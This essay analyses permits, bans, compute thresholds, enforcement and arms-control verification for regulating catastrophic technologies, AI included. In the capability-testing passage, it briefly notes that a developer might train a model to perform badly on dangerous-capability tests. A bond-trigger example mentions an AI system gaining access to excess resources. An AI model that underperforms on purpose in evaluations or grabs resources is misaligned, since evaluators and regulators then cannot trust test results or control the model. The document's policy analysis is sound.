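Scientists can calculate how much different gases warm the climate, but the regulator must also choose the period over which to compare them. New Zealand issues permits to import hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* weight each gas by its warming effect over 100 years compared with carbon dioxide. On that basis, a tonne of HFC-23 counts about ten times as much as a tonne of HFC-134a. Over 20 years it would count only about three times as much, because HFC-134a does most of its warming early.

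### Weights that banks estimated themselves

Bank regulators use risk weights to decide how much capital a bank must have. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement, a bank needed capital of at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 per cent, most home mortgages 50 per cent, and loans to the governments of rich countries zero. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for the same amount of these mortgages, and none for loans to those governments.

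These weights were rough judgements, and banks gained by choosing assets whose weights were too low. Many European banks still gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero shortly before Greece restructured its debt in 2012, cutting the face value of privately held bonds by more than half.

The second Basel Accord, published in 2004, was meant to make the weights more accurate. With their supervisor's approval, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does, but it also needs less capital if it reports a lower risk.

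*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines German loan records. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights. The banks reported lower probabilities of default for loans already under their models, yet those loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models estimated. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

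A better model should find that some loans are safer than a standard weight implies, so lower weights alone would not have shown a problem. *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2013) attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average weights to real differences in their assets. But the committee also asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers, and their answers differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10 per cent. To limit the advantage banks could gain from using their own models, the committee agreed in 2017 that a bank's risk-weighted assets under those models must eventually be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give.

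Banks can check their models against thousands of defaults, but a laboratory or AI company estimating its own chance of causing a catastrophe would have no comparable record. A regulator would therefore find it much harder to detect a biased weight.

Weisbach considers letting a bank with more capital than it needs sell a regulatory credit to a bank with less, which banks cannot do now. The average level of capital would stay the same, but the weaker bank might fail and start a panic. To address this, he suggests either a minimum level of capital for every bank or an exchange rate that becomes steeper as the buyer's capital falls. He knows of no modelling that shows whether the system would work.

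### Counting computing operations

Compute is attractive as a proxy for danger from AI because more of it generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount in advance. For a typical language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

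6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A training run of 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations is at 60 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer doubled the amount of training data, the model would exceed the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count in the compute calculation.

An inspector can check the result against the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the training run should take about 17 days. If the chips were busy for 50 days, the developer would have to explain the difference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. It also notes that there is no industry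 standard for measuring and reporting compute, so two developers could count the same work differently.

### What escapes the count

Estimates of training compute often cover only the final run of a model's initial training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many techniques applied after initial training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a 20-fold increase or more. With a gain equivalent to five times the compute, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. Besides initial training, the EU's rule counts compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks, and for other work to improve the model before its release.

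Developers and users can also improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. The example model would use as much compute as its training did after processing 30 trillion tokens, and a popular model can process more than that. Most of this compute is for ordinary requests, however. If the regulator required permits for all of it, a company answering millions of harmless questions might need more permits than one using the same model to plan a few cyberattacks. If the regulator exempted this compute, developers could avoid the cap by training less and using more compute for each answer.

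A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose the example model generates 1 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the large model's training compute. Generating the data takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the EU's rule would include. The total is still about 4 per cent of the large model's training compute, although the small model may have acquired much more than 4 per cent of its abilities. The regulator could also charge for part of the large model's training, but it would have to decide how to divide that compute among all the distilled models.

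A company could also get round a threshold by splitting the work. It could train a model in stages under different owners, or train several specialised models and combine them, keeping each run below the limit. A simple permit system removes the incentive to split, because two runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP need the same number of permits as one run of 6 × 10^24. But it also treats ten small models as equal to one large model with ten times the compute, even if only the large one could cause a catastrophe. A developer could then buy permits from many harmless projects and use them for one dangerous one. The regulator could require more permits per FLOP for larger runs, but that would make splitting profitable again.

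Some dangerous systems use very little compute. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug design program, to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In effect, the order weighted compute spent on biological data 1,000 times as heavily as other compute. A regulator using such weights would have to check what data a developer had used, which is much harder than counting operations, and decide how to treat a model trained on a mixture.

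### Why a fixed cap loosens

The most serious difference between compute and carbon is that the same amount of compute will probably produce a more capable model next year than it does today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs compute C today will need C/g^t after t years. If g is 3, a fixed compute limit will, after two years, allow a model that would take nine times that limit to train today.

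Estimates of g vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate at about three times a year, based on the falling price of running models after adjusting for cheaper hardware and for competition. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher argued for a far higher rate for matching capabilities that other developers had already reached, but he warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

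| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOP | How much a fixed cap loosens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 times |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 times |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 16 times |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3,600 times |

Scher's figure is the least certain, but it measures the ability to catch up, which matters most to a regulator trying to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach. The rate may also depend on model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. A single correction for all models would then be too strict for some and too loose for others.

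A regulator could reduce the cap each year, but it would need to know g. If g were actually four, a cap cut to a third of its previous level each year would still loosen by about a third annually. Some researchers have proposed permits for "effective compute", adjusted to a base year as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, partly because the answer depends on which measure of performance is chosen.

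Saving permits would make this worse. If efficiency tripled each year, a compute permit saved for two years would allow a model as capable as nine permits would have allowed when it was issued. Unlike European carbon allowances, compute permits would therefore need to expire quickly or lose value each year, which would give companies a reason to use them immediately.

### Compute as a first filter

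*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger duties rather than a ban, as it does under the EU's AI Act. The threshold would not affect most small companies and academic researchers.

A proxy for risk can be much less accurate if regulators use it as a filter than if they let companies trade it. If a harmless model exceeds a filter's threshold, its developer pays for an unnecessary assessment. In a permit market, the developer could shut the same model down and sell its permits to a buyer who might use them for something dangerous. A filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold, so the EU also allows the European Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

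Testing capabilities directly would give a better idea of the danger, but the results would be even harder to trade. Testers can choose different methods and reach different conclusions, and they can miss a dangerous ability that the model has. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests. Most of the results come only after training, but the developer would need the permits before then.

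*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer as a whole instead of each model. The rules would apply to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, and would cover areas including security and how a company uses its models internally. This avoids most of the problems of deciding where one training run ends and another begins. A company could not escape the rules by splitting a training run or by moving compute from training to use, although it might try to divide into separate companies.

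Spending is also a proxy, and it would miss a small group that had copied a powerful model or cheaply built a dangerous biological one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million in annual revenue. These duties attach to the company, which cannot trade them or pay to avoid them.

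## Which rule is easier to monitor and enforce within a country?

A government can enter buildings and seize records inside its own territory. A ban is often easier to check than a permit system, but firms usually have more to gain from breaking a ban, so it needs a heavier penalty or a better chance of detection. Which rule is easier to monitor and enforce depends on how visible the activity is, how tight the cap is and how much violators own.

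### When a ban is cheaper to enforce

Economists usually prefer a tax to a ban, because firms that gain enough from an activity can pay the tax and continue. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argued that a ban can still be better if its violations are easier to discover. In one of their examples, if selling alcohol on Sundays is illegal, an inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can report a sale. If the government taxes Sunday sales instead, the shop can record them as Saturday's, and the inspector has to go through the accounts.

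In the model, every firm's activity does the same harm, but some firms gain more than the harm they cause and others gain less. Enforcers, who might be officials hoping for promotion or neighbours who want the activity to stop, act only if a conviction is worth the trouble. An unpaid tax and a breach of the ban cost the same to prove in court, but only the unpaid tax costs anything to detect.

Suppose ten firms each do $7 million of harm. Five gain $10 million from the activity and five gain $2 million. With no rule, all ten operate, at a net loss to society of $10 million. A ban stops them all, which brings the net loss to zero. A well-enforced tax of $7 million would stop only the five firms that gain least, leaving a net benefit of $15 million. If it costs $50,000 to prove a violation and another $200,000 to find an unpaid tax, the best rule depends on what a conviction is worth to the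 enforcer:

| Value of a conviction to the enforcer | Best rule that anyone will enforce | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $50,000 | None | −$10 million |
| $50,000 to $250,000 | Ban | $0 |
| More than $250,000 | Tax | $15 million |

The government could offer larger rewards until somebody enforced the tax. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that this would also encourage enforcers to bring bad cases and would make false convictions more likely. They acknowledge that bans are crude and that firms look for ways around them. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed through elaborate swap contracts instead.

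### Do permits have the same weakness as a tax?

In this model, permits share most of the disadvantages of a tax. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that neighbours and competitors can rarely tell whether a firm has produced more than its licence allows, so the regulator has to measure production itself.

If that is too expensive, the regulator may count something simpler. In *The choice of policy instruments to control pollution under costly enforcement*, Chávez, Villena and Stranlund (2009) mention a market in Santiago, Chile, for permits based on emission capacity. Under such a rule, the owner of a boiler that runs 2,000 hours a year could sell its permits to the owner of an identical boiler that runs 6,000 hours. The emissions covered by those permits would triple, although the number of permits had not changed.

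Permits are easier to check when each one covers a single large, visible activity. For example, if every dangerous experiment needed its own permit, any member of the laboratory's staff could ask to see it.

A ban loses much of its advantage when the forbidden activity looks like a lawful one. A passerby can see that a shop is breaking a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but can't see whether a virus laboratory is breaking a ban on a few kinds of experiment. A threshold ban also requires almost the same measurements as a permit system for firms near the limit, although the regulator can ignore firms far below it.

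### When a ban drives the activity underground

Becker, Murphy and Grossman dispute the idea that a ban is cheap to enforce. In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), they argue that governments usually have to spend a great deal to find and punish illegal producers, who in turn spend money on hiding. Their main example is the drug trade. In a competitive illegal market, the price has to cover all of the producers' costs:

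price = (c + a)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is the cost of producing a unit legally, a is the extra cost of avoiding detection, and F is the punishment for each unit that the authorities find. The odds of being caught, v, are the chance of being caught divided by the chance of escaping. The factor (1 + v) appears because producers who are caught also lose their goods.

Suppose a unit costs $10 to produce legally and another $2 to hide, the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, and the punishment is equivalent to $20. The odds of being caught are then 0.25, and the illegal price is $20, twice the legal price. Becker and colleagues report that most estimates suggest demand for illegal drugs responds weakly to price, with an elasticity of about one-half. At that elasticity, doubling the price would reduce sales from 100 units to about 71 but raise buyers' total spending from $1,000 to about $1,414.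 In a competitive market this spending only covers costs, so enforcement would reduce consumption but draw more resources into the illegal trade.

A ban may also change who carries out the activity. When the United States prohibited alcohol, most legal producers left the business, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Smugglers later exploited restrictions on refrigerants too. If a catastrophic technology were banned, the new producers might be good at hiding but bad at preventing accidents.

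Becker and colleagues prefer to legalise and tax the good, while keeping the same threat of punishment for anyone who sells it untaxed. In the example, a tax of just under $10 would let legal sellers slightly undercut illegal ones. Consumption would still be about 71 units, but each would cost only $10 to produce, and the government would collect the rest of the price as tax. They assume that the government can punish underground sellers severely enough and that making a good illegal does not by itself reduce demand much. They admit the evidence on the second assumption is unclear.

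Permits would have the same advantage as the tax, as long as buying one costs less than operating illegally. A cap tight enough to push the permit price above $10 would make illegal sellers cheaper again. If the government wants no activity at all, there are no legal sellers to undercut the illegal ones, so a prohibitive tax has the same enforcement problem as a ban.

The model allows for bans on very dangerous activities. Becker and colleagues calculate that, with an elasticity of one-half, a costly campaign against drugs is justified only if each unit does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to its user. Many activities would fail that test, but one with an expected loss of $100 billion and a benefit of $10 billion would easily pass unless enforcement was extremely expensive.

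### How large must the penalty be?

A firm that cares only about money breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses. Let d be the chance that the authorities detect a violation and F the penalty, including any profit they confiscate. Under a permit system, a cheating firm saves the permit price, p, so deterrence requires

d × F > p

Under a ban, the firm cannot buy the right to operate, and cheating brings in the whole profit, V. Deterrence then requires

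d × F > V

Suppose a project would earn $1 billion and a permit for it costs $100 million. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $200 million under the permit system and $2 billion under the ban to deter violations. If violators must also buy the missing permit, that purchase would make up $100 million of the $200 million.

In this case, better detection lowers the penalty needed to enforce the ban, but not below the penalty needed under the permit system. Even if easier checking raises the ban's chance of detection to 90 per cent, its penalty must exceed $1.1 billion. Because the profit is ten times the permit price, the ban would need the smaller penalty only if its chance of detection was more than ten times as high as under the permit system.

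This advantage of permits shrinks as the cap approaches zero. For example, ten firms might have one project each, with profits of $100 million, $200 million and so on up to $1 billion. With nine permits, the price settles between $100 million and $200 million, because it only has to deter the firm with the smallest profit. With one permit, the price must be at least $900 million to deter the firm with the second-largest profit. At 50 per cent detection, the penalty would then have to be at least $1.8 billion, nearly as much as under a ban. Permits therefore do little to reduce the temptation to cheat when a regulator wants to allow very little of an activity.

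### What does the regulator need to know?

The ten firms would also gain different amounts from breaking a ban. If the penalty is $2 billion, a 5 per cent chance of detection would deter the least profitable firm, but deterring the most profitable would take a 50 per cent chance. A regulator who doesn't know how profitable each firm is has to watch all ten as closely as the most profitable one. With nine permits priced at just over $100 million each, a chance of slightly more than 5 per cent would deter every firm, and the regulator could work out the required chance from the market price.

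Chávez and colleagues prove a version of this result for pollution. They compare tradable permits with untradable limits for each firm, counting the costs of both cutting pollution and monitoring. If the regulator does not know each firm's cost of cutting pollution, untradable limits cannot be cheaper overall than a competitive permit market.

Malik (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Choice of Policy Instruments for Controlling Pollution*, showed that enforcement can cost more under permits than under direct limits. According to Chávez and colleagues, that result depends, except in a special case, on the regulator knowing the firms' costs. But their model assumes that audits are perfectly accurate under either rule. If auditing a permit holder takes months of measurement and auditing under a ban takes only a quick visual check, the advantage that Glaeser and Shleifer describe could outweigh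 the better information from the permit price.

### How cheating spreads through a market

In a permit market, one firm's cheating affects the others. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, showed that a firm will hold too few permits to cover its emissions if the expected fine for a small violation is below the permit price. If the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation, cheating reduces demand for permits and lowers their price, which gives every firm, including the honest ones, less reason to cut its emissions.

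Suppose firms would emit 200 units if permits were free, and 2 fewer units for each dollar a permit costs. With a cap of 100 units, permits cost $50. If one firm hides 20 units, demand for permits falls by 20 and the price drops to $40, at which firms emit 120 units. This exceeds the cap by the same amount the firm hid, but other firms emitted some of the extra units legally.

Malik thought violations of a permit system would cause the most trouble in markets with few participants, which he expected to be the most common kind. If the authorities caught one firm violating the rules and it started buying permits again, the price would jump and all the other firms might have to adjust. The permit market for a catastrophic technology could easily be this small. A ban has no permits, so a violation cannot affect other firms through a permit price, although it may tempt competitors to break the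 law too.

### Cheating in laboratory markets

Researchers have few violations to study in the best-known real markets, because compliance with the American sulphur dioxide scheme and a similar scheme in Los Angeles was very high. Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, created artificial markets with 176 students, some of whom took part more than once. The instructions did not mention pollution. Students in groups of eight earned money by producing an imaginary good. They needed a permit for each unit, but they could produce more than their permits allowed.

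Each session had 12 rounds of five minutes. Students could trade permits throughout each round but had to stop producing after four minutes, so they had one last minute to buy permits for any excess production. Each student then faced a 35 or 70 per cent chance of a random audit. The fine rose with the size of the violation.

When each group had 28 permits and enforcement was strictest, the expected fine for the first excess unit was about $13 in experimental money, roughly the average permit price. Students exceeded their permits by an average of 0.3 units. Under the weakest enforcement, the expected fine was less than $2, permits cost about $8, and students exceeded their permits by an average of 3.5 units. The excess was about 28 units per group, which brought each group's total to about double its cap.

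Murphy and Stranlund repeated the experiment without trade. Under the weakest enforcement and the same total limit, the group's excess was again about 28 units, but the students who gained more from production accounted for most of it. They exceeded their limits by 5.0 units on average, and the others by 2.1. With trade, the averages were 3.7 and 3.3. An inspector enforcing untradable limits should therefore concentrate on the firms that gain most from the activity. In the permit market, the inspector had less basis for choosing whom to inspect, although students who in theory would buy permits cheated more than those who would sell them.

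In a permit market, stricter enforcement also raises the reward for cheating, because firms that stop cheating buy more permits and push up the price. This partly offsets the deterrent. *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2004) reports an earlier experiment in which violations still fell because the direct deterrent was stronger than the price effect.

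A sudden rise in clean-up costs can have a similar effect, because it makes permits more valuable while the penalty stays the same. Stranlund, Murphy and colleagues found in *Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets* (2018) that such shocks caused significant violations. When the regulator made audits more likely as the average permit price rose, cheating almost disappeared. Raising the fine as the price rose reduced cheating but did not end it. The version published in 2019 reports that some student participants sold permits cheaply, apparently to keep the fine low.

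Allowing firms to save permits makes honest reporting more important. In *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011) found that when participants could save permits, high penalties for holding too few had little deterrent effect, and the main difficulty was getting participants to report their emissions truthfully. A firm that hides its emissions does not appear to be short of permits, so it avoids the penalty for a shortage.

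These experiments support the basic condition that the expected penalty must match the permit price. They are a weaker guide to how companies would behave when a single violation could be worth $1 billion, because the participants were students who typically earned about $14 plus a $7 attendance fee.

### When settling up later is too late

Like firms in the European carbon market, the students produced first and matched their permits to their output afterwards. This delay can be harmless even when the activity is dangerous. If every experiment carries the same small, independent risk, a laboratory that does one too many in January can buy an unused permit from another laboratory in December. The total risk over the year stays the same, provided that the seller does one experiment fewer.

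The arrangement fails if the danger depends on passing a certain level. Suppose disaster follows if total activity exceeds 110 units in a year, and the regulator sets the cap at 100. If ten firms each exceed their permits by 2 units, the total reaches 120. Each firm may have intended to comply by buying spare permits in December, but there would be none to buy, and reductions the next year cannot undo the disaster.

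A regulator could avoid this by requiring firms to hand over permits before they start. Firms could still trade permits, but they would have to estimate the size of a project in advance and stop when they reached that size. The regulator would have to measure the activity as it happened. A ban has the same problem if inspectors discover violations only afterwards, but they can at least treat preparations as a warning. Under a permit system, preparations are lawful and show only that the firm may soon need a permit.

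### Violators who cannot pay

Fines have the same weakness as liability when a firm owns too little to pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose the firm with the $1 billion project still has that profit when the authorities catch it. It can pay the $2 billion penalty only if it owns another $1 billion. The less it owns, the more certain detection must be:

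| What the firm owns besides the profit | Most it can lose | Detection needed under a ban | Detection needed under permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 5% |
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | 67% | 7% |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 91% | 9% |
| Nothing | $1 billion | 100% | 10% |

If the firm has already paid out the profit to its shareholders and owns less than $1 billion, the ban will not deter it even if it is certain to be caught. Becker and colleagues note that when people cannot pay a fine, governments have to punish them in other ways, such as imprisonment, which cost more than fines. Governments can also close the laboratory or seize its equipment, which prevents the next violation rather than just making it unprofitable.

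The problem is much worse when a firm pays only for the harm it causes. Suppose the project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $10 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a firm worth $1.5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1.5 million and it will not buy the safeguard. Shavell argues that such a firm takes care as if the accident could cost no more than its assets. A fine for breaking a safety rule works better, because the authorities can set it below what the firm owns and collect it before any disaster.

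### Insurance, fees and catastrophe bonds

Compulsory insurance can make a firm consider losses larger than its own assets. If the firm had to insure against $20 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. If the insurer waived that premium for firms with the safeguard, the safeguard would be worth buying. With only $1 billion of cover, the premium would be $1 million, and the firm would rather pay that than buy the safeguard. Insurance therefore works only if the cover is large enough and the insurer can check what the firm is doing. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot meet these conditions for extreme AI risks, because they have no stable record of past losses and one disaster could exceed the capital of any single insurer.

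The government could instead provide the cover and charge a fee, as Trout proposes for AI developers. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million in the example, and the safeguard would save the firm all of it. The American government had such a scheme for nuclear plants, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. Trout objects that this gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the size of the plant.

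Charging in advance largely solves the problem of limited assets, since a firm that cannot pay is not allowed to start. But a firm could train its system secretly and pay nothing. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter a firm from avoiding a $100 million fee, the same as for a permit at that price. Trout also concedes that governments could not pay for an existential disaster. For such a disaster, the scheme would work as a tax and provide no real insurance.

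Catastrophe bonds would use investors' money instead. AI Frontiers suggests that developers sell bonds and put the proceeds into a separate fund. The developer pays investors each year for taking the risk, and if a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence, which would be easy to check.

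AI Frontiers guesses that the expected loss would be 2 per cent of the fund a year and that investors would demand 10 to 14 per cent a year. At those rates, five developers each paying about $10 million a year would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. This would cover at most 0.5 per cent of the $100 billion loss in the example, but AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

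Developers with worse scores on an independent index would pay more, to encourage safety. If a bad score raised a developer's payment from 10 to 14 per cent on $100 million of bonds, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, too little to justify a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. With $1 billion of bonds, the surcharge would be $40 million a year and the safeguard would pay for itself.

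The bond also has to specify when investors lose their money. AI Frontiers notes that waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set level, would be faster, but the event might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. If the bond paid out whenever losses across the industry passed a certain total, careful developers would share the cost of careless ones. Investors may also be reluctant to buy the bond, since a disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall at the same time.

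AI Frontiers expects the surcharge to also reduce the chance of human extinction, because safer developers would pay less. That effect depends on whether the index rewards precautions against the worst disasters. Investors would have little financial reason to check, because they would lose the same $500 million whether a disaster cost $1 billion or ended civilisation.

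## Which rule is easier to verify between states?

A government can search laboratories on its own territory, but it needs a rival state's consent to search laboratories there. Without consent, it must rely on satellites, spies and defectors. A ban seems easier to verify under these conditions, because one sighting of the forbidden object proves a violation, whereas inspectors checking a limit must establish the total. The size of this advantage depends on whether anything lawful looks like the forbidden object and on how much harm a small violation could do.

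### Why zero looks easier

Suppose a state has 200 sites that could each hold one missile, and inspectors visit 10 of them at random. If missiles are banned and the state has hidden 20, the inspectors have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one, and one is enough to prove a violation. Suppose instead that the state is allowed 100 missiles but has 120. The inspectors would find six on average, compared with five if the state had kept to the limit. Chance could easily produce that difference. To prove a violation beyond doubt, they would have to count 101 missiles.

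A ban can also cover factories, test flights and crew training, all of which remain lawful under a limit, so outside observers have more chances to notice a violation.

### A ban on one class of missile

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, new methods of verifying missiles made the treaty possible.

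Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. They could then visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. These inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty specified.

Even this ban required some close measurement. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but continued to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20, so seeing one outside the factory did not prove a violation. American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk for 13 years, checking vehicles large enough to carry a missile and scanning some of the containers inside them. Soviet and later Russian inspectors similarly monitored a factory in Utah.

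In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. American officials later said that Russia had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Russia said that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres. Both countries agreed that the missile existed, but the ban depended on a range threshold, so seeing the missile could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which ended the treaty.

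### Counting warheads

The START treaties limited longer-range nuclear weapons without eliminating them. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Fifty missiles of a type assigned 10 warheads counted as 500 warheads, whatever they carried. This rule let each side count missiles, which was easier than counting warheads. START I expired in 2009.

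New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, based on the number actually on each missile. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identification number and notified each other when they moved one. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile carried, chose one missile and counted the objects on its nose. The hosts could cover these objects to protect design secrets.

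If a base had 50 missiles and had secretly loaded extra warheads on five, one inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of choosing an overloaded missile, and ten inspections would have a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one. Bombers were harder to count because they do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime. Each therefore counted as one warhead, although some could carry up to 20 cruise missiles.

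The identification numbers gave the limit some of the advantages of a ban. If inspectors found a missile that was not on the list, or one that carried three warheads but was listed with one, they had proof of a violation without counting the whole arsenal. A permit system could do the same by attaching each permit to a particular machine or building. The method depends on the state declaring its objects in advance, and inspectors cannot use it to find a base that the state has left off the list.

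The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would observe the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that Russia was willing to keep to the limits temporarily, while the United States wanted a new agreement that included China. Moscow said in October that Washington had not responded to its offer, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026).

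The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in November 2026 but announced no agreement beyond a pledge to hold talks (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China does not want to accept limits while its nuclear arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

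The ban and the limits have both lapsed, and the way they ended gives little reason to prefer one to the other. Inspectors could check both kinds of rule while inspections continued.

### The small hidden stock

A ban is easier to verify than a permit system, but missing a violation is more dangerous under a ban. Suppose a state hides 50 nuclear warheads. If its rival has 1,550, the hidden weapons change the balance by about 3 per cent. If every other state has given up its weapons, the cheater becomes the world's only nuclear power. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly warned that a crisis in a disarmed world could start a race to rearm, in which the first state to succeed would have a great advantage.

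A ban therefore needs inspectors who can find smaller violations. If they can reliably detect a hidden stock of 100 warheads but often miss anything smaller, a limit of 1,550 may be safe enough and a ban may not be. The INF Treaty largely avoided this problem because both sides kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles that could reach the same targets. A few hidden SS-20 missiles would have broken the treaty without giving the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

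A cheater's advantage may not last. Other states could rebuild their weapons if they kept the knowledge and some of the factories, and missiles that nobody can openly test become less reliable over time. But keeping that knowledge and those factories would also let a state build weapons faster if it decided to cheat.

The objection matters most when the danger comes from one state gaining power over another, and less when it comes from accidents. A secret laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year adds about the same risk whether other laboratories are working or have closed, so the same number of missed violations is tolerable under a ban as under a limit.

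### When the same materials have lawful uses

A sighting proves a violation only if it has no innocent explanation. Suppose 1,000 buildings in a country contain large fermenters, and 10 of them make biological weapons. If an agent finds one of the 1,000 at random, the chance that it is a weapons plant is 1 in 100. The agent must then learn what the plant makes, how much of it, and why, which can be harder than counting missiles.

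The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans weapons made from chemicals that industry also needs. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The convention therefore allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes if their types and quantities fit those purposes. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, a state may hold up to one tonne in total for research, medicine or protection. For phosgene, a plant must report production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. Because the ban includes caps and thresholds, inspectors must measure quantities to enforce it.

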